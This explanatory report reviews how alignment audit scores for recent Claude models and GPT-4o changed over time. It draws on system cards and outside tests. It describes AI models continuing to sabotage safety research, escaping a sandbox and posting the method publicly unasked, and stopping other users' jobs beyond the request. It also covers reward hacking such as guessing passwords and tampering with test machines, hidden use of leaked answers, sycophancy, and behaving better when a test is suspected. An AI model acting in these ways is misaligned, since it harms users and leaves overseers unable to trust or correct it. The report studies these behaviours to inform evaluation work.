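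The investigator and the judge are both versions of Claude. Anthropic found no sign that they favoured Claude models when they audited Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. As the investigator, Mythos Preview drew out more worrying behaviour than older models could, so an absolute score can get worse just because the investigator has improved.

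The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), his review of that model's system card. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model, but Mowshowitz argues that the evidence shows only that it scored best on automated tests. He accepts that the behaviour those tests check for has improved. His objection matters most for behaviour that depends on whether anyone is checking.

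### A small decline and a quick recovery

Leike reported that misalignment scores fell during 2025, and they were still falling in April 2026. A narrower test measures the later part of this improvement. It places the model partway through a difficult task, with little time and no one to ask for help, and the model fails if it does something destructive or gives up without a proper attempt. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's reading of Anthropic's chart, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Destructive actions made up 0.3 percentage points of Mythos Preview's 0.8%.

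The audits after that no longer show a steady improvement.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Overall result in Anthropic's audit |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Better than Opus 4.6 on nearly every safety measure |
| June | Mythos 5 | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview, level with Opus 4.8 |
| July | Opus 5 | Better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

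Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview and behaved slightly worse, but later results for Opus 5 make it unlikely that this decline in June was a turning point caused by greater capability. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 161 for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Yet Anthropic recorded better scores for Opus 5 than for Mythos 5 on a variety of measures of behavior.

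Chance may account for part of the difference. In the June comparison, all the models scored very low on harmful actions taken on their own initiative, and the margins of error mostly overlapped. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall ranking, because two different investigators broadly agreed on it.

The audit also grew between April and June, from about 1,150 scenarios to about 1,450. The new version included 86 that began from real sessions chosen as good opportunities to subvert Anthropic or its safety work. Anthropic tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on the larger audit, so the harder scenarios can't by themselves explain why Mythos 5 scored worse. But because the scenarios changed, April's scores and September's can't be read as a trend.

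The best-supported explanation is training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the Mythos 5 assessment with the company's internal discussions, and published the model's review. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions as likely consequences of decisions made to improve the model in other ways. Anthropic did not describe those decisions, but one possibility is that it trained Mythos 5 to be less suspicious. That could easily explain why Mythos 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Mythos Preview but was also readier to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify.

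A test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that training may have a large effect. The institute gave models the record of a session in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research, then measured how often they actively continued the sabotage. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time, Mythos Preview 2% and Mythos 5 14%. Mowshowitz gives the figure for Opus 5 as 0.1%, less than a hundredth of the rate for Mythos 5, although the two models have similar general capability and were released weeks apart. Rates also varied between versions of a single model. In April, outside testers using the same kind of test found a rate of 12% in one unfinished version of Mythos Preview and 7% in a later one.

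Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their training, however. Mowshowitz suspects that Opus 5 is a smaller model, and Anthropic avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. Comparing releases can't separate these influences, because each new model may be larger than the last, be trained on different data, include fixes for faults found in its predecessor and undergo a revised audit. Its training data also contains more recent text, including public discussion of how companies test AI.

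Freezing the audit would make the scores comparable over time, but developers would keep repairing the faults that the frozen scenarios reveal, and future models might learn the scenarios from public text. Anthropic limits what it publishes about its scenarios for that reason. A company therefore has to choose between keeping scores comparable and using scenarios that are new to the model.

Comparisons between companies avoid some of these problems by testing all their models at once. Petri is a public audit tool with far fewer scenarios than Anthropic's internal one. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran it on Mythos 5 and its competitors, using investigator models from Anthropic and OpenAI and judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly all of the six measures. Favouritism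 is a less likely explanation for these results because some of the judges came from rival companies. But recent Claude models were also somewhat more likely to say that they might be in a test.

### Better aligned and more dangerous

The audits measure how badly a model behaves in situations that encourage misbehavior, which is only part of the risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. This helps explain how Anthropic could call the model both its best-aligned release and the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

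Besides harder-to-follow methods and looser supervision, Anthropic pointed to the greater harm that a more capable model can do when it goes wrong. None of these three reasons concerns how often the model fails. They affect the other quantities in

expected harm = tasks × failure rate × share of failures missed × damage per missed failure

The table applies this to two imaginary models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
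|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of failures missed | 10% | 30% |
| Undetected failure rate | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Damage per missed failure | $100 | $500 |
| Expected harm per day | $100 | $600 |

The newer model fails a fifth as often as the older one, and its rate of undetected failures is also lower. Expected harm still rises sixfold, because the newer model does twice as much work, the share of failures that go undetected is three times as high, and each undetected failure does five times the damage. Together these three changes multiply expected harm by 30, so the failure rate would have had to fall thirtyfold to keep it constant.

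Anthropic's evidence that each failure does more damage came from its own staff's use of its models. Early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, yet the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving those versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, testers asked it to escape from a sandbox and send a researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. A weaker model might have had the same tendency to publicize its success, but it would not have escaped the sandbox.

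Anthropic attributes the larger number of incidents mostly to the model's wider use and partly to slightly worse behaviour in the early versions. It reported no comparably severe cases in the final model.

Looser supervision, unlike the other two reasons, is a choice. An organisation could give a new model the same tasks, permissions and checks as the old one, which would avoid much of the added risk but also give up much of the benefit. Harder-to-follow methods threaten supervision more directly, but Anthropic's wording covered only casual oversight. Testers in the 24-hour review found that the model's competence made fabricated steps and wrong proofs harder, but still possible, to spot in transcripts.

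The statement about risk was a judgement, since nobody had measured the expected damage. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In September it raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing its greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The audit score was not the cause, since Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5.

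In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology objects to Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide. A client can decline to climb, but the institute thinks people are more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as the engine. This is a fair point about who bears the risk, including people who never chose to use the model. It doesn't change the arithmetic, and if anything it strengthens the case for counting damage as well as failures.

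A safety measure can also worsen an alignment score while reducing harm. Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with filters that pass some dangerous requests to an older, weaker model. Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older model answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But the older model's answers may be less useful to an attacker, which the audit score does not measure.

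### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. Researchers look for this evaluation awareness by counting how often the model remarks that it might be in a test, checking its internal activity for signs of suspicion, or asking it to tell real sessions from staged ones.

In June, the UK AI Security Institute showed models real sessions paired with artificial reproductions and asked them directly which was real. Guessing would be right half the time.

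| Model | Unprompted remarks in Anthropic's audit | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | – | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | About 30% more than Opus 4.6 | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | More than Mythos Preview | 78% |
| Mythos 5 | About the same as Opus 4.8 | 84% |

According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5 then made fewer such remarks but was slightly better than its predecessors at identifying tests. The institute also found that Mythos 5 never mentioned testing in one set of scenarios. It credits this mainly to new methods for making the scenarios realistic, but those methods hardly reduced the model's ability to spot a test when asked, so a model's silence about a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

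Models may have become harder to supervise in one way, by getting better at recognizing staged sessions, but even this ability is only loosely related to overall capability. Opus 4.8 was better than Mythos Preview at telling real sessions from staged ones, although Mythos Preview did much better on the hardest cybersecurity tasks.

How much this distorts the scores depends on when the model suspects a test. Anthropic's study of internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. Suppose it would misbehave in 10% of scenarios but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If its suspicion is random, it will misbehave in 7.1% of the audit's scenarios, a fall of 29%. Anthropic reported that deceptive behaviour fell by more than half between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Random suspicion at that rate could not explain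 the whole fall, even if Opus 4.6 never suspected a test.

But the model may not suspect tests at random. If the 29% included every scenario in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the audit would record no misbehaviour. There is some reason to worry about this, because Mythos Preview's clearest remarks about testing tended to come in the most extreme scenarios. However, some of those scenarios included a statement that the model was being tested.

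A better check is to suppress the internal activity associated with the model's suspicion that it is being tested, then run the scenarios again. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and saw no dramatic change in its behaviour. This makes it unlikely that awareness of being tested was hiding severe misbehaviour in the kinds of situation the audit covers. Leike similarly argued in January that such awareness explained little of the improvement during 2025.

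The check works only if researchers have found the right internal activity. Anthropic notes that its measures of evaluation awareness give inconsistent results, and suggests that the term may cover several different things. The check also can't make up for unrepresentative scenarios. A model that is unaware of being audited could still behave differently in the third week of a project if no audit has imitated that situation.

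### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies also test whether people like a new model. In April 2025, such testing led OpenAI to release a worse model, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the test results and user feedback over the expert testers' impressions.

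This is a real case of what Wen and colleagues produced in the laboratory, where approval rose without any gain in correctness, but this failure was easier to notice. Users complained almost at once, because flattery that pleases someone in a single reply becomes obvious over many. Since users quickly noticed what the release process had missed, the failure is better evidence of a poor choice of measure than of a model too subtle for its overseers. It also doesn't suggest a turning point in capability, because OpenAI had changed the reward rather than built a much stronger model.

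### Reward hacking by generation

A model can also earn rewards other than user ratings without doing what people wanted. In reward hacking, it scores well on a task without really doing it, for example by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem. Published rates of reward hacking have mostly fallen.

Anthropic gives models programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and counts how often they cheat instead of admitting that they can't do the task. Mythos Preview cheated less often than any earlier Claude model. It also cheated substantially less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on impossible tasks in ordinary desktop software. One such task was to forward an email that did not exist, and a model could cheat by writing the email itself.

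The longest series of measurements comes from training, where Anthropic tracked the share of attempts at a large group of programming tasks in which the model cheated and was rewarded for it. The rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for the models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that comparisons are not always exact because each model trained on a different mix of tasks.

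The rate of rewarded cheating can fall without the model becoming more honest. Anthropic found that unrewarded attempts were far more common than rewarded ones. Suppose a model tries to cheat on 20% of tasks and one attempt in 200 earns a reward, so the rate of rewarded cheating is 0.1%. If the developer closes half the loopholes, the rate drops to 0.05% even though the model tries just as often.

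The ranking of models also depends on the kind of cheating. Opus 5 had the best audit scores of its time, but when programming tasks accidentally contained the answer, it was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use it without telling the user. Earlier models did this about as often as Mythos 5.1.

Results were much worse when models operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic gave its models tasks that began at a login page but didn't give them a password. Every production model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain one in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the test computer in more serious ways.

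Anthropic traced this behaviour partly to its own training. Some tasks had accidentally shown a login page without giving the model a password, so training rewarded models that got in by guessing "admin". An audit then found that around half of the company's computer-use tasks either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training until it could repair them.

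The company had checked these tasks before using them, but the older models it used for the checks were not capable enough to find the loopholes. It also had not rechecked old tasks after improving its procedure. Here a model did become too capable for its overseer, without persuading or deceiving anyone. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can discover more of the hacks that stronger ones later use if they get much more computing time and better instructions. A weaker overseer can therefore recover some of its accuracy, but each check takes more computing time.
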